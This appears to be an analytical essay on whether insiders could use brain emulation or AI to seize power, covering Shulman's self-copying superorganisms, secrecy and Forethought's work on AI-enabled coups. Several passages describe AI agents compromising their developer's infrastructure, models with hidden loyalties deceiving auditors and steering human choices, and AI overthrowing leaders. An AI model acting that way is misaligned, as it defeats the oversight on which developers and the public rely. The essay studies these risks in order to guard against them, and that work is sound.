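Operators could test copies much more thoroughly than anyone can vet human staff. A security service can offer a recruit a fake bribe only once or twice before the recruit grows suspicious. The operators could offer a bribe to one copy, delete that copy, and offer a larger bribe to a second copy that knows nothing about the first offer. After a thousand attempts, they would have a good idea of what it takes to corrupt this person. But they would learn only about the temptations they had thought of, and only about copies that had been running no longer than the ones they tested.

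Resets could also make money. People's output varies a lot with tiredness and boredom, so operators could save an emulation at its most productive moment, start a copy from that moment for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. In an unregulated market, emulations who accepted deletion could then outbid the others for hardware and become the majority. A project might therefore adopt resets for commercial reasons and end up with an unusually obedient workforce.

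A superorganism might also be harder to deter. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, giving them a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism could regard the same losses as routine deletions and replace the lost copies as it built new hardware. This assumes that enough computers, power stations and chip factories would survive, which seems optimistic because they would be the obvious targets.

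### Who would accept deletion

The method works badly if the copies mind being deleted. A copy that expects deletion has reason to bargain, work slowly or try to escape. Operators could delete it anyway, but they would then have to control a million frightened copies held against their will. Shulman therefore wanted people who would consent to deletion, and he drew on the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why some might.

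Parfit held that "Relation R", rather than personal identity, is what matters in survival. Relation R is psychological connectedness, psychological continuity or both. Connectedness means direct psychological links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness, like those that tie an old woman to the child she once was. If operators delete a copy and start another from last night's file, the new copy has nearly all of the deleted one's memories, plans and character. Someone who agrees with Parfit could think that only a day has been lost. In 1994, Hanson compared a similar loss to waking up after a night of drinking with no memory of it. Sandberg, in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, calls such losses "partial deaths" and suggests that they may not be as bad as ordinary deaths.

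Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives as a copy. Parfit's best-known test case is a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which Shulman cites, about 36% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% the view that the traveller dies. In the 2020 survey, about 35% chose survival and 40% death. The 2020 survey also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, and about 27% chose survival and 54% death.

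These figures probably understate how many of the first people scanned would accept deletion, because the attitudes that lead someone to volunteer for a destructive scan also make deletion easier to accept. But a reset involves a greater loss than the teletransporter, which preserves all of the traveller's memories. A reset copy loses its memories since the file was saved, and someone willing to use the teletransporter might still object to losing a week in which they had fallen in love. The replacement is also a sibling of the deleted copy rather than its continuation, and Shulman acknowledges that the survey question doesn't cover siblings.

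People could accept deletion without agreeing with Parfit. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her projects and commitments. He expects the best candidates to combine such values with high productivity and a relaxed view of identity. This describes a devoted follower better than an insider who wants to rule.

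### Hanson's objections

Hanson objected in 2008 that twins fight and that ideologues split into factions. The comparison with twins is fairly weak, because twins have lived separate lives since birth, while two fresh copies may have diverged only an hour ago. Ideological movements are a better comparison, because their members can agree on a doctrine and still quarrel over what it requires and who should lead. Resetting the copies would keep factions from hardening over the years, but two copies with different information could still disagree on their first day.

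Hanson replied to the paper at more length in a 2011 post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thought Shulman was treating values as a small file that every part of a large system could share with little effort. In real minds, values may be closely connected to everything else. When parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort. Hanson noted that organisms and small teams often enforce a lot of shared loyalty, while species and nations achieve much less. He concluded that emulation might make united groups somewhat larger than they are now, but gave no reason to expect one that covered the world.

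Hanson also questioned how much shared values help copies coordinate. Even people with the same goals can coordinate badly, while property, contracts and trade can let people with different goals work together well. An emulation could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson pointed out that farmers have long lived with the risk of starving if their land didn't produce enough. Accepting such a deal would take much less than devotion to a superorganism. Since emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other people's copies, applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort.

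Finally, Hanson argued that selecting for extreme loyalty could have drawbacks. Evolution and culture have already shaped human minds over a long time to work in loyal teams, so making them even more loyal might make them worse at something else, such as mental agility.

These are good objections to a prediction about the whole economy, but they are less reassuring about a coup. Insiders would need a group large enough to run a government's computers, police and army, not one that spanned civilisation, and a few trusted units at the right moment might be enough to start. Contracts are also a poor substitute for loyalty in a coup. No court will enforce an agreement to overthrow the state, so the conspirators would need copies who kept their promises anyway.

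### One executive and a thousand copies

Suppose a chief executive has $1 billion, one office, a spouse and two children. Colleagues scan the executive's brain and start a thousand copies. Each copy remembers earning the money, running the company and having dinner with the family the night before.

The copies' identical preferences make the conflict worse, because each copy wants the same fortune for itself. An equal split would give each copy $1 million. At the LessWrong memo's central price of $40,000 an hour, that would run a copy for 25 hours, whereas the whole fortune would run one copy for nearly three years. If an emulation cost $8,000 a year, each share would last 125 years and the money might not be worth fighting over. The copies would still compete to be chief executive, since a company has only one. If they took turns of a day each, they would wait almost three years between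 turns. No sharing arrangement of this kind would work for the family.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argues that an emulation could turn money into power more easily than a billionaire can today. A billionaire needs management skill, because an organisation run by a poor leader usually fails. An emulation could spend the money on more copies of itself, all working towards a common goal, so a thousand times the resources could mean a thousand times the capacity. That may be true if the goal is to cure a disease or win a war, but it is false if the goal is for one particular person to be rich and important. A reader of Hanson's post made a similar point, arguing that copies who all believe the individual is paramount would gain little from sharing that belief. They would need to value the orders of a particular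 hierarchy above their own lives, and could then disagree about almost everything else.

Before the scan, the executive could promise that one copy, chosen by lot, would have the old life and the rest would serve. Every copy would remember making the promise. But 999 of them would lose the draw, and if the executive had risen by breaking promises, all the copies would share that habit.

If the scan destroyed the executive's brain, no original would be left to give orders, and the copies would have to choose a leader from among themselves. If the scan were harmless, the original would keep the legal title to the money and the job, and the family would still recognize the original as the executive. The copies would have no claim to any of this, but they would remember being the person who gives the orders. Some might obey out of fellow feeling. Shores (2011) argues in *Misbehaving Machines*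 that a replica would diverge from its original over time, so that feeling might not last.

Resets would not solve this problem, because they would stop only the copies from changing. The original executive would keep ageing, making compromises and changing their mind. After five years, each new copy would still be loyal to the executive as they were on the day of the scan, and might decide that the present executive had betrayed their shared aims. The original could order a new scan, if the method allowed it, but would then have to test the new copies from the beginning.

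Paying for the hardware and having obedient administrators would give the original more dependable control over the copies. An executive who wants subordinates would do better to copy a loyal assistant than to copy themselves. Copying oneself makes more sense for someone who would be content for any of the copies to end up in control.

### What a reset costs

A copy that goes back to its saved state forgets what it has learned since. If each copy works for ten days and spends the first day reading its predecessor's notes, the project loses 10% of its computing to handovers. If the notes grow until they take five days to read, it loses half. Notes also leave out a lot of what makes someone good at a job, such as a feel for which experiments are likely to fail.

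Shulman's remedy is to take a new snapshot after a copy has learned something useful and start later copies from it. But the new snapshot also preserves any change in values that came with the learning. Operators would have to repeat their loyalty tests on each new snapshot. If a copy had become both more skilled and less loyal, they could not keep the skill and remove the disloyalty unless they understood the brain well enough to edit it.

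*Shulman On Superorgs* adds that specialists would be hard to combine. If one copy masters chip design and another masters persuading investors, there may be no easy way to merge their expertise into a single mind. A project that insists on one standard file must therefore use the copy that is best on average, which may be much worse at each task than the best specialist.

Resets would disrupt some jobs more than others. A prison guard or a censor does roughly the same thing every day, so operators could reset one nightly with little disruption. A researcher trying to make emulations cheaper has to build on months of earlier work. Resets would therefore suit a regime already in control better than a project still trying to get ahead.

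Human staff might also refuse to carry out the deletions. Koene (2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical problems of developing a working one, and Shulman's methods would also involve deleting very large numbers of healthy copies. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon jokes that Big Brother could reboot people from disk to keep their goals fixed, but acknowledges that moral objections might prevent a system that repeatedly tests and restarts people. Those objections would be strongest early on, while the staff running the computers were still human.

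### Who can switch the copies off

Whoever administers an emulation's computer can pause, edit, copy or delete it. The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski starts from Sandberg's observation that anyone with access to the system could do this, and that an emulation might never detect an illicit copy. In *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), he adapts Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one person is vulnerable to another if they need something in order to flourish, can get it only from the other person, and the other person is free to refuse. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so a person is less vulnerable if several independent suppliers could provide what they need, or if rules limit a supplier's freedom to refuse.

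The first emulation would be close to the extreme case. One project would have the only working software and probably the only suitable machine. No law would yet govern what the project's administrators could do to an emulated person. Chomanski thinks competing institutions would protect emulations better than a single central authority would. Competition would give the first copies somewhere else to go, but by then other projects would have emulations too, and most of the advantage of being first would be gone.

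Going first could therefore be a bad move for someone who wants power, and how bad depends on what they control beforehand.

An engineer who uploads may already hold the administrator's passwords, but if a destructive scan kills the engineer, a colleague will take over the console. Until the copy escaped, it would have less power than the colleague running it. The copy would still know the system's weak points and might find a way out. Salamon mentions hacking as one way copies of a single person could take over. Colleagues who knew this would probably keep the machine off the network, at least at first.

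An executive has authority over the engineers but can't check their work. After the scan, the board might appoint a successor, and the courts might treat the executive as dead. The engineers could also secretly run another copy of the executive and ask it for passwords or compromising secrets. If it refused, they could repeatedly reset it and try a different story. The executive's official copy would have no way of knowing.

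Officials could use the law and the police to seize the building, guard it and make suppliers keep the power on, so their copies would be the safest from outsiders. But the officials would still have to trust technicians to tell them what was running on the computers. The police also obey whoever holds the office, so if an official died in the scan, a successor would control that protection.

All three therefore have a reason to let someone else go first, or to leave an accomplice to run the computers. The accomplice would need to be extraordinarily trustworthy, since for a time they could seize power themselves. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) asks whether it would be ethical to terminate an emulation that stops working on the project because it no longer sees the value. The operators would be physically able to do so whether or not it was ethical.

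The dependence would end if the copies administered their own machines, guarded the buildings and maintained the power supply. Some copies would then have administrator powers over the rest, including the power to reset them. Someone would have to reset the administrators too, or their values could drift while everyone else's stayed fixed. The copies could take turns doing this job, but whoever chose the saved state from which everyone restarted would still determine the next government's views.

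### Stolen computers and stolen minds

People other than administrators might also interfere with an emulation. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that the danger from emulation depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal.

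Processor time would determine how many people each side had. A group with one emulation and the ability to break into other people's machines could use the stolen time to run more copies, who could break into more machines. In one of the exchanges that Hanson and Yudkowsky collect, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs. A group of copies might do the same, and the first to try would have the most to gain. States that feared this would have a reason to strike early. Open Philanthropy reports Eckersley's concern that rival groups of emulations might attack one another preemptively out of fear, and that the attacks could escalate unexpectedly.

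Someone could also steal an emulation. A thief with a general's saved state would have the general's knowledge of the defences and could interrogate one copy after another. Hanson expects most emulations to fear "mind-theft", because it could lead to slavery, torture, exposed secrets and lost investments. If the insiders' power depended on a few files, one theft could give a rival the same workforce. The stolen copies might still be loyal to the people who trained them, but the rival would control the computers running them and could test them for weaknesses.

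Running the first emulations on stolen processor time looks hard. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents working in step. A signal in optical fibre travels only about 20 kilometres in one 100-microsecond step, so a thief could not run an emulation on hacked home computers around the world. They would have to take over most of a large data centre, and its owner would notice. Theft becomes a serious threat only if emulations come to need much less hardware, which would also make a large number of copies possible.

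Eckersley and Sandberg's conclusions about openness also depend on whether computers can be secured. If projects can secure the computers that run emulations, publishing the technology makes it safer, because many groups can run emulations and nobody can take another group's hardware. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may be more dangerous, because anyone able to steal processor time could use it to run an army of emulations. The paper cites some arguments that good security is achievable, and tentatively recommends open science and open-source software.

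Security of this kind protects owners from thieves, not from insiders who already control the machines. Perfect security would help those insiders, because nobody outside could get in to stop them. The recommended openness would limit them, since rivals with the same software could run copies of other people. But rivals would also need a scanner and a great deal of hardware, which published code would not provide. An open project would also make it easier for outsiders to see how close the first emulation was, and that warning might be more useful to them than the code.

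Openness would also give AI developers working pieces of a brain, which critics of emulation research worry about. But *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* also predicts that a closed group would be too isolated to work out how to make AI safe. If that is right, insiders who kept everything secret for safety would give up outside scrutiny and still not learn how to make AI safe.

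### How long insiders could keep it secret

The plotters would have trouble hiding a laboratory full of microscopes, but they could more easily conceal whose brain it was scanning, because the technicians who image slices of tissue don't need to know the donor's name.

At the LessWrong memo's prices, running one copy would cost roughly $15 million to $58 million a month. A small company's finance department would notice that. Insiders at a large AI developer with a million chips might be able to hide it, since one emulation would use 1 to 4% of the chips and an engineer could label the job as a training run. A thousand copies would need 10 to 40 million chips, too many to disguise this way. At present computing requirements, a few insiders could hide an emulation only while there were too few copies to be dangerous. If the requirements fell a thousandfold, a thousand copies would need only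 as many chips as one does now.

The number of people who know the secret probably matters more than the number who work on the project. Suppose, for illustration, each person who knows has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it in any month. Ten people would then have an 11% chance of exposure over a year, while 1,500 people would have a 78% chance in the first month. Plotters would therefore try to tell almost nobody and let everyone else think the work was ordinary.

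Large secret projects have worked this way. More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project, most without knowing its purpose, and the American public learned of the bomb only after the attack on Hiroshima. Yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the design to the Soviet Union, the rival its leaders most wanted to exclude, and did not confess until 1950. A rival that obtains leaked information still has to build the factories, and Salamon notes that the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a bomb.

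In a more recent case, Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013 that revealed XKeyscore, a tool the American National Security Agency (NSA) used to search its surveillance records. Snowden had worked as a systems administrator and copied many classified files before the agency realised. An insider who wanted to steal a saved state might well hold the same kind of job.

Official oversight had done little to reveal the surveillance. Open Philanthropy records Eckersley as saying that the secret court supervising the NSA had historically been a rubber stamp and often had few details of the programmes it approved. He thought analysts could probably invent reasons that would satisfy an audit, though he stressed that the public knew little about how the auditing worked. He said the United States protects whistleblowers poorly, especially those with security clearances, and pursues officials who disclose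 classified wrongdoing. A classified emulation project would have the same protection from scrutiny. Its staff would risk prison if they told a journalist which person's brain they had scanned, and the supervising body might see only what the project chose to show it.

These cases are a biased sample, because historians can study only the secrets that came out. They suggest that a few insiders with official cover could hide a running emulation for months and possibly years, and that a private group without cover would have less time. Secrecy might also become easier as the plotters replaced employees with copies, because employees can talk to a reporter, a spouse or the police, while copies on an isolated machine can talk only to the people their administrators allow.

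## What studies of insider power grabs at AI developers show

AI developers are the nearest existing comparison for an emulation project, since small groups there already direct large digital workforces. Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy, published the most detailed study of how such a group might take over a country, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. The study doesn't discuss emulation, so this section's comparisons with self-copying are inferences.

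### Who might try it

*AI-Enabled Coups* considers AI that outperforms top human experts at skills useful for seizing power, including weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. It argues that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to use such AI for a coup. This list largely matches the people who could influence an emulation project, but engineers are less prominent in it. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said the best-placed staff would be those who shape an AI's personality and goals late in training.

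A plot might need little force. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that a military coup succeeds when soldiers come to believe that all the other soldiers already accept the new leader. Soldiers don't want to fight on the losing side, so a group that controls a tenth of the armed forces might win if the rest do nothing. If the same is true of a coup that uses emulations, insiders could start one with far fewer copies than they would need to staff a government, though the copies would still need weapons they could operate.

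Holding on to power is harder than seizing it. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it gave way to a more democratic one. A leader with enough AI workers or uploaded copies could replace the people who refused to cooperate.

### Loyalty by training and loyalty by copying

Forethought names three risk factors for coups. One is singular loyalty, meaning that a leader could replace soldiers, officials and workers, who might refuse an order, with AI systems that obey only the leader.

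According to the paper, AI is unlikely to be this obedient by default, because there will be pressure to make it follow laws and ethical norms. The paper describes ways this pressure could fail. In one example, a company trains an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction. Some staff want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers successfully argue that this would reduce productivity. The AI will therefore help prepare for a coup as long as the preparations are legal. In another example, a military under threat rushes to deploy robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which comes first when the two conflict.

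A copied insider would start with the insider's aims, so it would not have to be trained to adopt them, and staff would have no written rules to argue about beforehand. But copies of a chief executive might all want the executive's job, while an AI, having never held that job, might serve without wanting it.

A trained AI therefore looks better for a leader who mainly wants obedience, provided the training works. If the training is unreliable, uploading themselves has one advantage for insiders, because they know their own aims directly, while a company can only infer an AI's aims from tests. Insiders could still misjudge how obedient their uploads would be, since they have never had to take orders from another version of themselves.

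### Hidden loyalties

A leader who can't openly demand obedience might try to obtain it secretly. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a hostile state, a company executive or anyone else with power.

Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI project the most likely beneficiary of an insider power grab. If the project's internal AI systems already obeyed the executive, they could make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive too, and that generation could do the same to its successors. The military might eventually buy systems descended from them. Auditing only the finished product could be too late, because the AI systems that helped build it might have spent years preparing it to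 pass the auditors' tests.

People can conceal an allegiance without technical help, so a copy of an insider could lie to an auditor as easily as the original could. The auditor also could not trace the copy's loyalty by searching training data, because that loyalty would come from a lifetime of experience. But an auditor who knew whose brain had been copied could easily guess whom the copy served. No army would expect guards copied from a company's chief executive to be neutral. The plotters would therefore have to hide the donor's identity or copy an officer who seemed neutral and whose real allegiance was secret.

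Uploaded copies couldn't pass on a loyalty by redesigning themselves unless someone learned to edit brains. But copied engineers could work on AI and might build their own loyalties into it. Self-copying would then give insiders trustworthy staff for starting an AI-enabled coup.

### Sharing an AI and sharing a person

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to AI with skills that would help in a coup. Forethought expects access to narrow in two ways. Fewer projects will be able to compete, because costs are rising, AI may accelerate its own development, and governments may merge projects for security. Fewer people within each project will have access to the best models, because the developer may withhold dangerous abilities from the public and even from most employees, and human researchers will no longer need access once AI does the research. Executives could still demand unrestricted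 use.

One study calculates that by 2030 a single project might run 1 to 10 billion AI workers, if each needed no more computation than a human brain. Because AI can work around the clock, the study treats this as equivalent to 5 to 50 billion people. The project's executives might also be able to hide how capable the AI was. When the study was written, developers had no obligation to tell the public what their internal models could do.

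At an emulation project, exclusive access would mean control of the scanner and the computers, which might be harder to break up than exclusive access to AI. An AI developer can give legislators, auditors and rival officials accounts on the same AI, so that each side has equally good advice. If an emulation project gave them copies of its chief engineer, they would have capable assistants whose sympathies lay with the engineer. To share the benefits fairly, the project would have to scan people whom the other groups trusted, and it could perhaps scan only one a year.

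### Routes to power

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI:

- A head of state or commander could order it to attack, if its designers had given that person's orders too much weight.
- A developer could use a secret loyalty to take control of it.
- Someone with much better hacking tools than everyone else could seize some military systems and disable others.
- A leader with exclusive access to AI for weapons research could secretly build a new force.

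If the military hasn't already deployed autonomous weapons, only the last route works. It is also the hardest to believe, since AI would have to invent the weapons and robots would have to build them before anyone noticed.

AI could also help with older methods of seizing power. An elected leader could use it to plan campaigns, find legal loopholes, watch opponents and replace officials who object. Davidson calls the gradual removal of every check on a leader's power an "executive coup" and gives Venezuela as the best example. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, but Davidson thinks they are less secure against executive coups.

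The study's main scenario combines all three risk factors. In 2030 the American government merges its leading AI projects into one, Project Prometheus, under a fictional director, Dr Nathan Reeves. After the project develops an AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, and an AI adviser that only he can consult suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. Outside testers don't detect this loyalty because the project's methods are far ahead of theirs, and the military deploys drones and tanks built with these systems. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

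Like the well-meaning insiders in Shulman's account, Reeves starts out believing he is keeping a dangerous technology away from worse people. His first step, replacing staff with software, also looks like ordinary automation. He could not have disguised emulation this way, because a destructive scan would have killed either Reeves or the loyal researchers he copied, and those deaths would have been harder to explain than layoffs.

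### Whether AI makes self-copying pointless

If AI can supply a loyal workforce, insiders have little reason to upload anyone. This conclusion is not in Forethought's analysis, but it follows fairly directly from it. With AI, nobody has to die, the leader stays in office, and no copies compete for the leader's job.

AI workers are also far more numerous. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. That is about 15 times the number of emulations that all the world's AI chips could run, by the LessWrong memo's estimate. AI agents can't do everything a skilled person can, but they can already do some things that no person has managed. OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents together for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize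 Problems in mathematics.

An insider who distrusted AI might still prefer copies of themselves, and a recent incident gives some grounds for that distrust. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company found its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Plotters relying on AI agents would have to worry about the same behaviour, and they could hardly ask outside experts to investigate.

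With so few copies available, though, insiders would get more from using them to supervise AI than as a workforce. Copies could hold the passwords and approve the most important decisions, but even twenty copies of an executive could not check much of the work. Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and people read about 50 of those. Reading all the flagged records would take about 2,000 times as much human review, and would still leave out the tens of millions of records that the software doesn't flag.

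Advanced AI might also make emulation possible sooner, by tracing neurons in images, planning experiments and writing the brain model, though this is another inference. If it is right, emulation is more likely to matter within the careers of today's insiders. But the case for preferring copies is weaker, because an insider who distrusts AI too much to use it in a coup should also distrust a copy that AI has built. If AI did most of the science, an AI with its own aims could tamper with the copy, and the insider might be unable to tell.

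The redundancy argument therefore seems right about seizing power but less convincing about keeping it. Forethought suggests that coup leaders could rule indefinitely by having AI preserve and pursue their goals, but some would want to keep ruling in person. Once in power, they could order a scan openly, choose who ran the computers, and wait for a method that had already worked on other people. Uploading might therefore appeal more to someone who already ruled than to someone plotting to seize power.

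### Objections and replies

Forethought accepts that a person who seizes power through AI may end up handing it to the AI. An AI might hide its own aims, help a leader stage a coup, and later remove the leader. But this objection only concerns who rules afterwards. The coup would still have happened, and the public would be no better protected.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, argued that the danger might deter leaders from trying. An executive who manages to create a secretly loyal AI has learned that an AI can hide its loyalties, and should wonder whether this one is also deceiving them. Filan thought even a 5% chance of this should put off people who already have comfortable lives.

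Davidson replied that the company could train its AI to pass outsiders' tests while keeping better tests for itself, so fooling auditors would not show that the AI could fool its makers. He added that a company about to deploy its AI widely would already have accepted some risk that it was deceptive, and making it loyal to the executive might not increase that risk much. Filan answered that a plotter would need to spread the AI further and faster than an honest company, especially into the military. Davidson called this a good point and agreed that worried companies would hesitate.

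Filan seems to have the stronger argument here. A plotter would also have to send away most of the people able to supervise the AI, since they would probably oppose the coup, and their absence would make it easier for the AI to take over. But this danger deters only leaders who believe in it. Leaders who gave power to their own copies would run a similar risk of being overthrown by them, although the copies would share their preferences.

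Another objection is that company coups are technically difficult. Davidson told AXRP that someone might discover a model's secret loyalty years later by running new tests on a stored version. Weapons would also run on hundreds of specialised AI systems, not one general model, and Davidson said a developer might find it impossible to keep hidden control of them all while contractors and military security staff reviewed the designs. A president could avoid this problem by openly demanding that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, and Davidson wasn't confident that the American Constitution, read line by line, would forbid it. This supports Shulman's view that a state is better placed than a firm to take power with emulations, because officials have less to hide.

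Filan also asked why other people wouldn't use AI to stop the plot. Davidson answered that under exclusive access their AI would be worse than the plotters', and that under singular loyalty they might have equally good AI but could not install it on the government's robots. Similarly, rivals' AI might help opponents understand a coup by emulated soldiers, but it would not give them control of the soldiers' weapons.

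Davidson could not think of a case in which an arms manufacturer had used its own weapons to overthrow the government it supplied, which gives some reassurance. Davidson explained that weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the state, and that several manufacturers would have to conspire. AI could remove both obstacles if it replaced the soldiers and one company's AI designed most of the weapons. Copies of uploaded insiders could also serve as the soldiers, but a project with no arms business would still have to obtain weapons.

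Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and called the figure "very made up". He supposed that two doubtful steps, such as a leader deciding to do something outrageous and the technology working, each had a 40% chance. Those figures multiply to 16%, and Davidson wondered whether the total should be higher because either a company or a president could make the attempt. The estimate, which does not address emulation, is useful mainly as a sign that someone who has studied the subject considers a coup unlikely but far from negligible.

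### Models that stay inside the company

The strongest AI models are often available only to their developers. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article on the news site Axios. Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models were safe to release, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

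This is good evidence that exclusive access can arise, even without a plot. If employees succeeded in withholding a model because it is dangerous, their own executives would be among the few people able to use it. An executive planning a coup could publicly give the same reason for withholding a model, so outsiders can infer very little about the owners' intentions from that decision. The same would be true if a project kept its first emulations off the market.

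### How much of the research AI does

AI is doing a quickly rising share of the work of AI development. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating more of this work to AI, though no system can yet design its own successor unaided. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude, Anthropic's model, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. At OpenAI, agents did 3.1 days of work for each day of human work in mid-August and 5.7 by November.

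People were still essential in 2026, so Reeves could not have dismissed his researchers that year. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention, according to OpenAI. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

People still decide what to research and which models to deploy, with chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees at the top. Pistillo and colleagues mainly worry that once AI takes over these decisions too, which the companies expect in 2027 or 2028, a misaligned AI could shape its successors. The risk of a coup by human insiders, which they don't write about, may be greater in the stage before that, when AI does the work but a few executives still give the orders, because the employees who might have refused or talked to a journalist are gone.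 Companies have an obvious commercial reason to automate, though, so while the trend makes a coup easier, it isn't evidence that anyone is planning one.

Human approval may also be a weaker check than it seems. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. How much the agent influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway. Still, a secretly loyal AI that only gave advice could have considerable influence if executives and officials usually followed that advice.

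### Experiments on hidden loyalties

Researchers have built models with hidden loyalties to test whether auditors can detect them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 language models, each with one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked directly.

In a more specific test, summarised in *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) altered freely downloadable Qwen-2.5 models to favour a particular person or group, but only under certain conditions. Auditors who had a realistic level of access and could see only the models' answers failed to tell the altered models from ordinary ones. Direct questioning never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what form it took.

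These results show that a hidden loyalty can go undetected when a model is interviewed, but not that it could escape an auditor with full access to the training data and the model's internal workings, or that it would spread through generations of more advanced AI. The loyalties were also narrow. Favouring someone in a few situations is much less than a model would have to do to help overthrow a government. The researchers built the models to improve detection, so the experiments are not evidence that any company has built models secretly loyal to its leaders.

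*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that one publicly available model systematically checked a particular individual's views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. Its developer, xAI, said this behaviour was unintended and emerged because the model had information about who made it. Davidson told AXRP that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, was openly changing Grok's instructions to promote political views he liked. Users would see the same bias whichever explanation is right for a given answer, which makes intent hard to infer. The case shows that a widely used model can favour its owner, but it doesn't show that the owner wanted to seize power.

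### Who controls the company

Davidson thinks few checks on the chief executives of AI companies are effective in practice. The best-known test came in November 2023, when the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

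The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last, so a formal right to stop an insider may offer little protection in a crisis. The staff's threat to leave worked because OpenAI could not operate without them, and the same threat could have worked against a chief executive they wanted to remove. It would be much less effective at a company where AI or uploaded copies did most of the work. The dispute was about who should run OpenAI, and nothing in it suggests that either side wanted to rule a country.

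In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were negotiating a new company structure, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that the proposed terms would give Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence. In the email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever acknowledged that Musk had said he did not want such control. He still objected because the structure would have given Musk that power whether or not he meant what he said.

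## Internal safeguards against insiders copying themselves first

An emulation project would have the weakness that Sutskever saw in OpenAI's proposed structure unless its rules limited what insiders could do, regardless of their intentions. Shulman proposed one such safeguard specifically for emulations, in which teams of copies from rival groups would do the monitoring. The other safeguards discussed here come from AI, nuclear weapons and company law, so applying them to brain scanning is an inference.

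### Rules for scanning

In its recommendations for AI developers and governments, Forethought notes that rules can range from laws to internal company policies, and that laws are harder to establish but also harder to remove. A rule about whose brain to scan would therefore be safer in a statute or a funding contract than in a staff handbook.

The table matches Forethought's main measures with rules that might do a similar job at an emulation project.

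| Forethought's measure for AI | Equivalent for scanning (inference) | Step it would block | Insiders it mainly binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people sign off on projects that use a lot of computing | Several independent people approve each scan, and nobody approves their own | Choosing loyal candidates | Executives, officials |
| Developers disclose who uses AI and for what | The project publishes its scanning order and explains any change | Choosing loyal candidates | Executives, officials |
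| No single person directs enough military AI for a coup | A limit on copies of any one person | Building a large workforce | Executives, officials |
| Developers log internal use and compare it with each user's duties | A register of every saved state and running copy | Running copies in secret | Engineers |
| Different teams control different stages of development | Scanning, modelling and computer administration have separate managers | Substituting a brain or stealing a copy | Engineers |
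| Outsiders audit AI for secret loyalties | Outsiders confirm whose brain each copy came from | Hiding whom the copies serve | Engineers, executives |
| Several parties share access to the best AI | Other groups nominate some of the people to scan | Keeping the workforce exclusive | Executives, officials |

No emulation project has tried these rules, so the only evidence is how similar ones have worked elsewhere.

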